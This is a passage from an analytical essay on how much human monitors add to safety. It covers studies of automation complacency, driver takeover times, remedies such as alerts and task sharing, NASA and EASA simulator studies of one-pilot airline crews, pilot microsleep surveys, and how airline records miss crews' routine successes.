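A broader set of experiments suggests that people cope worse with failures the more the machine normally does for them. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex control rooms, discuss a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For example, a system that recommends an action is more automated than one that only displays information, but less than one that also carries out the action. Onnasch's team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, and −1 that it always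 went with a lower one.

| Result | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve normal performance and reduce workload, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. The trade-off was sharpest in experiments comparing automation that only provides information with automation that also selects an action. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. A likely reason is that people who choose the actions themselves have to keep following the situation. However, the −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments.

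Rank correlations also leave out the size of an effect, so a designer cannot learn from them whether an extra step of automation will cause one more missed failure in a thousand or one in three. Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree.

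### Acting in time

Even a monitor who understands the danger needs time to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from the car's request, or the start of a critical event, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds overall, 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent, so drivers evidently take longer when they have more time.

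Whether 2.25 seconds is fast enough depends on the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. In the test-track experiments, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, so it was 58 metres from the obstacle with three seconds to go. If hard braking slows a car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs 27 metres to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). That leaves the driver 31 metres, or 1.6 seconds, to see the obstacle, realise that the car will not stop and get a foot on the brake.

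| Time before the driver brakes hard | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.0 seconds | Stops 12 metres short |
| 1.6 seconds | Just stops |
| 2.25 seconds (average in urgent situations) | Hits the obstacle at 47 km/h |
| 2.72 seconds (overall average) | Hits it at 63 km/h |
| 3 seconds or more | Hits it at 70 km/h |

Steering allows slightly more time. A car that accelerates sideways at 4 metres per second squared moves 2 metres in one second, so the driver has about two seconds to begin steering. That is less than the average takeover time in urgent situations. Most of the test-track drivers still avoided the obstacle, but they had been able to glimpse it 14 seconds ahead, and they had a strong hint when the car in front swerved. A remote supervisor would have less time than a driver, because the video and the command both take time to travel. If the two delays totalled 0.3 seconds, the supervisor would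 have 1.3 seconds to begin braking instead of 1.6.

How quickly drivers take over also depends on what they are doing when the problem arises. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same studies and found that using a phone or other handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average, while looking at something that did not have to be held added 0.29 seconds. Across studies, drivers who had to monitor the road took 2.14 seconds on average to take over, and those who did not took 2.80 seconds. A difference remained after Zhang and colleagues allowed for factors such as urgency and handheld devices, which supports having a person monitor the road rather than wait for a request to take over.

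In a 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people reacted to hazards later and came closer to a collision when they supervised a car that steered itself than when they drove. When driving, most of them acted before the hazard became urgent.

Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions come from these outliers. A few very slow responses pull the average above the typical time, but a car that allowed only the average would still give a large minority of drivers too little time. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times vary more between drivers in conditions where the average is longer.

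Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and concluded that drivers who have very little time to take over respond quickly but tend to overreact. This can make the takeover itself harmful. If the request comes very early, drivers may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. This could help only where the car recognises the problem in advance.

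### Applying the results to real monitors

Failures are much more common in experiments than in service. For this reason alone, experiments probably overestimate the coverage of human monitors, including the one in which 72 per cent of drivers avoided the obstacle. Even the more reliable computer in the flight simulation left the participant a fault to catch every five minutes on average, and the test-track drivers met an obstacle within half an hour. If a robotaxi gets into one hazardous situation every 10,000 hours, a supervisor who works 1,600 hours a year would encounter one about every six years, and would have had far longer to become complacent.

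Repeating the test on the same person does not solve this, because people expect another failure after the first. Zhang and colleagues found that participants took back control a full second faster the second time. Each participant therefore provides only one realistic result, and even with 76 drivers, the true share who would hit the obstacle under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 per cent.

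Participants also know that researchers are watching, which may make them more careful than they would be alone, but they can assume that nobody will let them get hurt. Some of the test-track drivers who crashed said that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous, and two had deliberately chosen not to intervene. Participants are rarely professional monitors, who may be better trained. These differences make it difficult to say whether the 72 per cent is too high or too low.

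Figures from real driving are different but hard to compare. Only five of the 129 takeover studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite data on 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers and calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the takeover studies. The people at the wheel were probably test drivers who expected to intervene, and if so, the figure is a poor guide to how quickly ordinary owners would take over.

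These experiments do not show how often a machine fails in service, and they rarely count harmful interventions, so they cannot measure the human contribution to safety by themselves. They are more useful for comparing conditions. For example, a handheld device will very probably slow drivers' responses on public roads too, even if the delay is not exactly 1.33 seconds.

### Remedies

Reminders make people look at the road. In their second experiment, Victor and colleagues had the car display a warning when the driver looked away for too long. The share of glances away from the road that lasted more than two seconds fell from 11.3 to 7.0 per cent, and nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. Many of these drivers still crashed, but the experiments cannot show whether the reminders prevented other crashes. In the first experiment, which had no reminders, the car braked by itself, so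 nobody knows how many of those drivers would otherwise have crashed.

Alerts help people notice a problem and respond to it. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, although only a few studies had compared them. But a person who relies on alerts in effect becomes an approver. Bainbridge considered alarms essential for rare faults, but asked who would notice when the alarm system stopped working.

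The flight simulation suggests that varying a machine's reliability could keep people alert, but it would not be worth making the machine worse to achieve this. The alternating computer left participants an average of 4.5 faults every ten minutes. If they caught 80 per cent of these, they missed 0.9. The computer that always caught 14 of 16 faults left 2, so its users had to catch only 55 per cent to miss the same number. Bainbridge also warned that operators would lose trust in a computer if designers artificially made it fail more often.

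Giving people a real part in the task may work better. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets in a simulated combat task. Participants responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they decided whether to fire than when the computer did everything. This fits the finding that people cope worse with failures once a machine also selects the action. Busywork is unlikely to have the same effect. Bainbridge observed that operators required to keep a log can write down numbers without taking them in, and holding a steering wheel did not stop drivers from crashing.

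Another approach is to return tasks to people periodically. Parasuraman and colleagues had participants do all three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, automated one of the tasks for ten minutes, then gave it back to them. Participants did about as well afterwards as before. This is encouraging, but ten minutes is too short for anyone to lose a skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical.

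Designers can also reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the machine is the backup. In *Adaptive automation*, the car's automation switched on when an eye tracker detected that the driver was looking away from the road. This arrangement keeps the person in practice while still covering lapses in attention. But each test drive lasted less than six minutes and included no other traffic or emergencies, so the study could not show whether the arrangement prevents accidents.

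Some problems come from how employers organise the work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases or looked for the system's typical mistakes. The study examined how people experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. A monitor who checks only for typical mistakes may miss unusual ones.

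Experiencing failures seems to make people react faster, and it might teach them that they have to act. But that lesson may not carry over to other types of failure. In the second test-track experiment, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the garbage bag, about the same share as among drivers who had not experienced the drift.

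Bainbridge saw the same limit in simulator training, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. She recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to known faults. Such training is expensive, and companies may find it hard to justify for a machine that rarely fails. But the monitors of such machines get the least practice on the job, so Bainbridge argued that they may need the most training.

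## Simulator tests and risk studies of smaller airline crews

The most direct way to measure what a person contributes to safety is to remove that person and compare the results. Researchers can't do this with passengers on board, but they can in a flight simulator. Airliners suit the method because they have two pilots. While one flies, the other monitors both the automation and their colleague, watching the instruments, reading out checklists and speaking up if something looks wrong.

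Aircraft makers and regulators have considered two ways of using fewer pilots. One pilot could sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, or a single pilot could fly the whole way.

### Taking a pilot away

NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, tested both arrangements in a Boeing 737-800 simulator certified for airline training. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues report that 36 pilots from five airlines, all men, formed 18 crews of a captain and a first officer. Over two days they flew from Denver towards Albuquerque around simulated thunderstorms, talking to a live air traffic controller. After a normal flight, they faced six kinds of failure: a hydraulic leak, unreliable airspeed readings, a fuel leak, a broken generator drive shaft, the loss of both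 generators, and a rudder trim that moved by itself.

The researchers compared three arrangements:

- two pilots throughout
- a reduced crew, in which one pilot rested, cut off from the sights and sounds of the cockpit, and could return only after a two-minute delay
- a single pilot

Different pilots faced a given failure in each crew arrangement, so nobody had already practised it with a larger or smaller crew. For the failures on which NASA published detailed results, each arrangement had six flights.

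The hydraulic leak drained one of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems shortly before the descent and disconnected one autopilot, though a second remained available. Crews of two started the correct checklist after 0.9 minutes on average, single pilots after 2.9 and reduced crews after 3.4. Most of the reduced crews' extra time came from the two-minute wait for the resting pilot.

Two of the six single pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One selected the wrong autopilot mode, and the aircraft dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. The other worked through checklists while the aircraft descended 12,000 feet over nearly ten minutes with no autopilot engaged. His air traffic control clearance allowed the descent, but he had not expected it. Nothing similar happened in the 12 flights with a second pilot. If such lapses were equally likely on every flight, the chance that both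 would happen to single pilots would be about 1 in 10, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

A second pilot could also introduce mistakes. In one reduced crew, the captain returned from rest, assumed the first officer had completed the early part of the checklist, and started further down. The crew never switched off an overheating pump, which could have burned out or caught fire.

Etherington, Collins and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure*, studied a failure that gives no warning at first. Reduced crews again started the checklist about two minutes later than crews of two. Training may not prevent confusion in this situation, since *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents* reports that unreliable airspeed can confuse even highly skilled pilots.

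The broken drive shaft set off many warnings at once, and pilots had to work out which checklist to run. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues found that four of the six crews of two ran the correct checklist before landing, compared with two of the six reduced crews and two of the six single pilots. One of the single pilots was too busy to run any checklist.

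*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, describes the hardest failure for which NASA published details, the loss of both generators. Pilots had to fly without an autopilot, at night and in bad weather, with a battery guaranteed for only 30 minutes. All six pilots flying alone turned back to Denver without asking whether the weather was better elsewhere. Three of the six two-pilot crews found an airport with much clearer weather, Grand Junction. One pilot flying alone forgot to extend the flaps and landed at 200 knots instead of about 140, and one reduced crew hit the runway harder than the aircraft's design limit. Both aircraft ran off the side of the runway before the pilots steered them back.

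Werfelman (2018), in *Cutting Back?*, quotes NASA's overview of the experiment as reporting that every crew landed safely. That overstates how well those two landings went, but nobody crashed in any arrangement.

A second pilot did not help when neither pilot knew what to do. After the generators failed, all but one crew lost cabin pressure, and no crew in any arrangement understood how to restore it. Two pilots with the same training tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, and risk analysts try to allow for this kind of dependence.

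### Workload and perceived safety

After each flight, pilots rated their workload from 0 (low) to 100 (high) and its safety from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). The average ratings from the pilot flying were:

| Failure | Rating | Two pilots | Reduced crew | Single pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic leak | Workload | 35 | 29 | 53 |
| | Safety | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Broken drive shaft | Workload | 47 | 42 | 67 |
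| | Safety | 1.75 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Both generators lost | Workload | 64 | 65 | 74 |
| | Safety | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

Single pilots reported the highest workload during every failure, but with only six flights per arrangement, the differences within each failure could be due to chance. Across all the failures, according to Werfelman, the increase in workload for single pilots was statistically significant.

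The safety ratings are weaker evidence than the missed checklists and the 200-knot landing because they depend on pilots' opinions of single-pilot flying. Pilots knew which crew arrangement they were in, and they have a professional interest in keeping two people in the cockpit. Those who flew alone rated safety as unacceptable even on normal flights, apparently because of what might have gone wrong.

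### The second pilot's marginal value

The experiment measures how much a second pilot adds when the first is already there, but it cannot show the value of having any pilot, because no aircraft flew without one.

The two values can differ greatly. After both generators failed, someone had to fly the aircraft by hand, so without a pilot it would presumably have crashed all six times. All six single pilots landed it. By this count, having one pilot prevented six accidents and adding a second prevented no more, although crews of two chose better airports and stayed on the runway. The small difference between one pilot and two is therefore not evidence that pilots contribute little, and a company could not use it to justify removing both.

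The absence of crashes also does not show that one pilot is enough. If each of the six failures was tested on six flights per arrangement, single pilots flew 36 flights with a failure. By the rule of three, 36 flights without a crash rule out only a crash probability above about 8 per cent. Even if single pilots crashed after 1 in 100 such failures, which would be a terrible record for an airline, there would be about a 70 per cent chance of no crash in 36 flights.

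The second pilot also does more than monitor. In the generator failure, crews did much better if the second pilot called out deviations while the first flew the approach, but the second pilot also found checklists, talked to air traffic control and asked about the weather. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of monitoring from the benefit of help with other tasks. The distinction matters because better automation might take over those tasks without being able to replace the monitoring.

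The results also depend on the cockpit. Etherington and colleagues point out that the 737-800 lacks the interactive electronic checklists and system diagrams common on newer aircraft, which would probably have eased the crews' work. The second pilot may therefore add less in a newer cockpit. Frequent failures probably also kept the pilots more alert than they would be on a quiet night flight.

### Europe's study of one pilot in the cruise

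The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both arrangements after aircraft makers approached it. The main question was whether one pilot could fly the cruise while the other slept. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations, and its aim is to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights.

Pilots are already alone at the controls for short periods. European guidance allows one pilot to take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The new arrangement would extend the time alone to up to two and a half hours.

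In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined about 25 situations, such as a fuel leak, a sick passenger or a sudden change of altitude. For each, they described what two pilots do now and asked what would replace the second one. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a pilot survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue and waking up. The other used an A350 simulator to study normal flying and failures. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) carried it out in Munich in September 2024 and described it in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*.

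The most serious hazard is that the only pilot on duty becomes incapacitated. In an earlier simulator study that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could detect incapacitation as well as a fellow pilot. If cabin crew checked every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

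A companion study, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), gives US figures on pilot incapacitation in the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, with all the deaths in aircraft flown by one pilot.

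This is better evidence of accidents prevented than anything in the NASA experiment. When one pilot collapses, the second is the only pilot left, and most of those 51 flights would probably have crashed without one. The charter figures are a less reliable comparison because the aircraft were different and the figures come from accident data, which may omit pilots who collapsed briefly and recovered.

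Complete incapacitation is rare. The companion study puts medical incapacitation at 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. But pilots in the project's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 hours, over 40,000 times as often. The survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and the reports probably include many cases of tiredness. If even a small share of the reported cases were serious, subtle incapacitation could matter more than complete incapacitation.

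A sleeping pilot is also a poor backup. People can remain confused or slow for up to 35 minutes after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

In the A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and few pilots took part. Crews also said they found it hard to resume working as a team. In the A350 experiment, most participants struggled to follow a rule that the woken pilot should stay out of decisions for a fixed time.

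Working alone was tiring in itself. Eighty per cent of the A320 crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Toilet breaks would also be a problem, because the pilot on duty would have to stay strapped in for longer than the two hours or so that healthy pilots usually go between breaks.

Finally, nobody would check the lone pilot's decisions. One pilot in the A350 experiment chose the wrong airport for a medical emergency and corrected the choice only after the other pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues expect that software could check some predictable tasks, but they found no substitute that covered everything a second pilot checks.

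### Unproven or unsafe?

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The researchers did not estimate accident rates with and without the second pilot, so they could not show that the arrangement was less safe overall.

Part of the uncertainty came from missing information. Manufacturers told Rutten and colleagues that future aircraft would detect incapacitation and help pilots brief each other, but did not explain how. Without those details, the researchers could not judge how well the systems would work, so the study could not have found them equivalent to a second pilot, however good they were.

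The study found that, with the technology it examined, a crew would notice a pilot's incapacitation later and lose most cross-checking during the cruise. Pilots would also have more chances to sleep, which might make them more alert for landing, but the researchers could not say whether they would be better rested overall. The evidence suggests that the arrangement would be less safe in today's cockpits but does not show by how much.

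It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who want to remove the pilot, because a rise in fatal accidents could take years to detect. But a regulator that demanded proof from accident statistics would never approve even a good change.

EASA plans to introduce new cockpit technology while keeping both pilots. A drowsiness detector could then be tested while a second pilot is still there to catch what it misses. This order is sensible, but a pilot with company may behave differently from one who is alone for two hours, so good results with two pilots would not fully establish how the detector would perform with one.

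### Manufacturers and unions

According to Ferraiuolo's *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (2025), the project consulted the aircraft makers Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, as well as pilots' associations. It avoided social media and public conferences because the subject was so sensitive.

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to handle long stretches of cruise, and that new systems and procedures can make up for the absent colleague. Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, in *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, make a similar case for smaller crews, saying that they could save money while maintaining safety if "properly implemented". Matessa worked for Rockwell Collins, a maker of cockpit electronics that would have much to gain from aircraft that need more automation and fewer pilots. (One of the researchers on the NASA experiment, Etherington,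 worked there too.)

Small jets provide some support for the manufacturers' case. Regulators have certified several, including the Pilatus PC-24, to fly with one pilot, subject to conditions on equipment. But if a second pilot prevents as many crashes per million flights on an airliner carrying 200 people as on a jet carrying 8, the airliner's second pilot saves 25 times as many lives.

The obvious motive for smaller crews is to save money, but the savings are uncertain. Rutten and colleagues did not expect economic benefits from the cruise arrangement unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. The UK's Aerospace Technology Institute was more optimistic about the economics in *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021), which also quotes a NASA director who asked whether flying with one pilot was a logical step towards flying with none.

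The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American union whose members' jobs are at stake, opposes any reduction in crew size. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) credits the excellent US safety record partly to having at least two pilots on board. That record cannot be used to measure how much the second pilot contributes, because there were no large airliners with one pilot to compare.

ALPA's *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* also argues that pilots can see, feel, smell or hear trouble before any sensor detects it. The NASA experiment offers some support, since several pilots said that in a real aircraft their ears would have warned them of the loss of pressure. This is a good argument for having a pilot but a weaker one for having a second, because a pilot flying alone could also notice these signs.

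ALPA's *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck* cites the NASA experiment as evidence that flying alone raises workload enough to reduce safety. That is a fair reading for the cockpit NASA tested, but the experiment does not rule out a future cockpit that makes one pilot safe enough. NASA's researchers ran the experiment partly to find out what such a cockpit would need.

### How alert are the two pilots?

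A second pilot can catch mistakes only while awake. In October 2026 the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, published a survey of 7,200 airline pilots in 32 countries. AVweb (2026) reports that 76.8 per cent had at least one microsleep, a brief, involuntary lapse into sleep, while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks.

The figure is self-reported and comes from the busy summer season. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, and people don't always know they have nodded off. The association also campaigns for better rest rules. Even so, microsleeps would be unusual only if the true share were far lower.

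The survey does not show how often both pilots are asleep at once, or for how long, but it allows a rough calculation for a single pilot. If every pilot has microsleeps at the same average rate, that rate must be about 1.5 per pilot in four weeks for 76.8 per cent to have at least one. If each microsleep lasts 10 seconds and a pilot flies 80 hours in those four weeks, a given pilot is asleep for about 51 hours in every million on duty.

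If the two pilots' microsleeps were independent, both would be asleep at once for only about 9 seconds in a million hours. But pilots on the same flight share the same early start or night shift. If all microsleeps fell within the most tiring tenth of flying hours, the total would rise tenfold, to about a minute and a half, still far less than the 51 hours that a pilot flying alone would be asleep.

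The durations and flying hours are assumptions, and a 10-second lapse in cruise is usually harmless because the autopilot keeps flying. Drowsiness is the larger problem, since a pilot may be slow and inattentive for an hour around each microsleep. Two pilots are much more likely to be drowsy at the same time than asleep at the same time, so a second pilot gives less protection against missed warnings than the calculation suggests.

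Manufacturers could reasonably use the survey to argue for planned sleep during the cruise, and unions could use it to argue against leaving one tired pilot alone. Neither can rely on airlines to know how tired their pilots are, because almost a quarter of the pilots surveyed said they fly without reporting that they are fatigued or unfit, and only 11.9 per cent trusted their airline's fatigue reporting system.

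## Airline records: routine interventions and flights the crew rescued

Airlines' reporting systems miss many cases of pilot fatigue and most successful interventions by crews. Investigators may spend years on a single crash, but when a crew spots a problem early and deals with it, the aircraft lands on time and usually nobody writes anything down. Accident files therefore contain many human failures and few human successes. Wald noticed the reverse gap in data on wartime bombers, which left out the aircraft that had been shot down.

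Even people who do file reports say little about what they did well. Holbrook and colleagues examined how NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, classifies events. The system had 14 categories for the type of anomaly, 17 for the main problem and 16 for contributing problems, but only 4 for how a controller responded. All 12 controllers the researchers interviewed had filed incident reports, but none had focused on their own successful actions. They regarded coping with disturbances as "what they get paid to do".

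In 2013 an international group published a list of positive factors for investigators to record, including "avoidance maneuver" and "providence". Holbrook and colleagues point out that a weakness of such lists is that actions such as abandoning a take-off are safer in some circumstances and more dangerous in others. An analyst who marks such an action as good because nobody got hurt therefore learns little.

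A better source is the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which a trained observer watches a crew on an ordinary flight and notes threats, errors and how the crew dealt with them. The Flight Safety Foundation described a training project that drew on more than 9,000 such observations. Unlike accident files, these observations include flights on which nothing went wrong. But the method starts from a threat or an error, so it can overlook a pilot who loads extra fuel and so never runs short. Crews may also fly more carefully when they are being watched.

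### NASA's search for successes

In 2018, Holbrook and colleagues set out to see whether they could find human successes in sources that already existed or were easy to create. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe a specific unplanned event. The pilots mentioned comparing their fuel with likely delays, listening to other crews' radio calls and slowing down for an aircraft ahead. Pilots who had hit a bird reported it over the radio. This added to their work and did not directly help them, but it warned the aircraft behind and let controllers alert other pilots and airport staff.

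The 12 controllers, who had 33 years' experience on average, also filled in a questionnaire. Ten said that they adapted at least once in every session at their position to keep traffic moving safely. Nine said that at least once a week they made decisions that no procedure specified. The researchers had beforehand given them a presentation on the value of such behaviour, which may have led them to report it more often. The replies are good evidence that controllers often improvise, but they do not show how often this prevents an accident.

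The team then searched flight recorder data for preventive actions. They took 500 flights that were too fast on approach when they reached 1,000 feet, and 500 that were not. A machine-learning program searched 60 variables for patterns that tended to come before the excess speed. The researchers then examined the 500 normal flights for moments when the estimated risk rose and fell again, which might mean that a pilot had stepped in. On one flight, the risk dropped sharply after the speed setting changed to a lower value. On another, it dropped after the pilot slowed the descent.

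This method could eventually count preventive actions across millions of flights, but in this assessment it produced two worked examples and no rate. The pilots avoided excess speed, which is a warning sign but far less serious than a crash. A recorder also cannot capture why a pilot slowed down, and the reason may have been unrelated to the risk.

A second search covered 980 departures from Barcelona. Before take-off, pilots must move the rudder, ailerons and elevators through their full range, but they can choose when. On almost half of the flights, they did this at the same right-angle turn, onto the taxiway beside the runway. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that pilots were choosing a moment when they had little else to do. That is plausible, but the data do not show whether this makes flights safer.

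They concluded that successes do leave evidence, and that researchers need recorders to find out what happened and interviews to find out why. They recommended that NASA define safety by the presence of desired behaviour as well as the absence of undesired behaviour. They did not estimate how many accidents people prevent.

### Can anyone test Safety-II?

The NASA assessment builds on Safety-II, which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel proposed. In the traditional approach, which he calls Safety-I, a system is safe if few things go wrong, and analysts make it safer by finding the causes of failures. In Safety-II, a system is safe if as many things as possible go right, which happens largely because people keep adjusting their work to the conditions. Holbrook and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

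Safety-II is hard to test. Crews make adjustments on nearly every flight, so adjustments precede accidents as well as safe landings. If analysts call an adjustment "resilient" when the flight ends well and an "error" when it ends badly, no flight could ever count as evidence against the theory. Holbrook and colleagues recognise this danger and criticise existing classifications for confusing good behaviour with good outcomes. They also acknowledge that turning the principles into practical tools is still largely an open problem.

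An approach is unstabilised if, for example, the aircraft is still too fast or too high when it should have settled into its final descent. The Flight Safety Foundation quoted observation data from 2011 suggesting that crews continued 97 per cent of such approaches to landing, in violation of their companies' procedures. Most of these landings were presumably safe, so one analyst could interpret them as skilled adjustment to circumstances and another as a bad habit that will eventually cause a crash.

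To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare the outcomes when crews continue an approach with those when crews break it off and try again. Safety-II is testable only if its supporters say in advance which adjustments should help. For example, they might predict that crews who discuss an alternative plan before descending will have fewer unstabilised approaches than similar crews in the same weather who do not.

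### A malfunction on one flight in five

*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) reports that, in safety audits, a malfunction was a threat to keeping the aircraft on its intended path on 20 per cent of normal flights. This is the most quoted evidence of routine human success, in the slightly different form that crews handle an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of flights. A crew might deal with such a threat just by watching a gauge.

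If the figure is accurate, 200,000 of every million flights have a malfunction. There are about 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights, so crews deal with about a million malfunctions for every fatal accident.

ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article by a NASA team in the pilots' union's magazine, goes further. It starts from 629,000 successful flights for every accident and calculates that pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. The arithmetic gives this figure if human error plays a part in 80 per cent of accidents (629,000 × 0.2 / 0.8). But the calculation assumes that every malfunction would have made the flight unsafe if the pilots had not intervened.

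The number of accidents prevented depends on the share of malfunctions that would have been fatal without the crew, which the audits did not measure. The table shows the number for four possible shares. The last column assumes 38.7 million flights a year, the world total for 2025.

| Share of malfunctions fatal without a crew | Fatal accidents prevented per million flights | Fatal accidents prevented per year |
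|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 77,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 770 |
| 1 in a million | 0.2 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.002 | 0.08 |

All four rows are consistent with 200,000 malfunctions and 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights. The right row also depends on what would replace the crew. Today's airliners would crash without a crew even if nothing malfunctioned, because someone has to lower the landing gear. The useful comparison is with an aircraft designed to fly itself, which would respond automatically to many common malfunctions.

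The working group that produced the 20 per cent figure also studied 26 accidents and found that malfunctions were a factor in 15 per cent of them, or about four. On these numbers, flights with a malfunction seem no more likely to end in an accident than other flights. Either most malfunctions are harmless or crews are very good at handling the dangerous ones. We can't tell which from these numbers, and four accidents are too few to conclude much from.

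Researchers could narrow the range by taking a random sample of malfunctions from observed flights and recreating them in a simulator, with the proposed automation and no pilot. The sample might contain malfunctions like those in the 20 reports that Chandra and colleagues read, all of which affected, or could have affected, the crew's control of the aircraft. In one, which software could have handled, an engine vibrated more and more during the climb, so the crew shut it down as their handbook directed and diverted. In another, several warnings came and went without matching how the aircraft was behaving. The handbook didn't cover this, and the crew turned back.

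A third crew found a computer fault before take-off and disagreed about how to read the list of equipment an aircraft may fly without. They took off, unaware that the aircraft was not safe to fly. On the final approach, the first officer's switch failed to disconnect the autopilot, so the captain took over with working controls and landed. This would count as a success in a tally of interventions, although the crew had put themselves in danger by misreading the list.

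### Flights that crews saved

Researchers can also look for human successes in flights that came close to disaster. In a study for the FAA, *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) analysed 14 airline accidents between 1988 and 2018 that ended better than one might have expected. In some, pilots adapted a procedure that did not quite fit. After an engine broke apart on a Southwest flight in 2018, the captain descended more slowly than the checklist advised because the aircraft was shaking. In others, pilots had to invent a solution, as when the crew of a TACA Boeing 737 landed on a grass levee after losing both engines in a storm in 1988.

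One clear rescue proves that crews can sometimes save an aircraft when its automation cannot, but even many rescues would not show how often this happens if researchers chose them because they ended well. Sarter and colleagues found their cases mainly in an FAA database of lessons learned and among winners of the pilots' union's airmanship awards. Both sources are unlikely to include crews who improvised and died. Extra pilots helped on half the flights, so those flights are poor evidence of what a standard crew can do.

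The study also left out the crews' mistakes, because its subject was their positive contributions. One of the 14 flights was American Airlines Flight 1400, which landed safely in 2007 after an engine fire. The official investigation found that the crew had prolonged the fire by interrupting an emergency checklist to do less important tasks.

### United 232

In July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 was cruising at 37,000 feet with 296 people on board when the engine in its tail broke apart. Debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which powered the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had thought losing all three so unlikely that no procedure existed for it.

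The crew first had to shut down the broken engine. Its throttle and fuel lever had jammed, so they closed a separate valve to cut off the fuel. An automatic system could have done the same if its designers had connected it to that valve and planned for a jammed lever.

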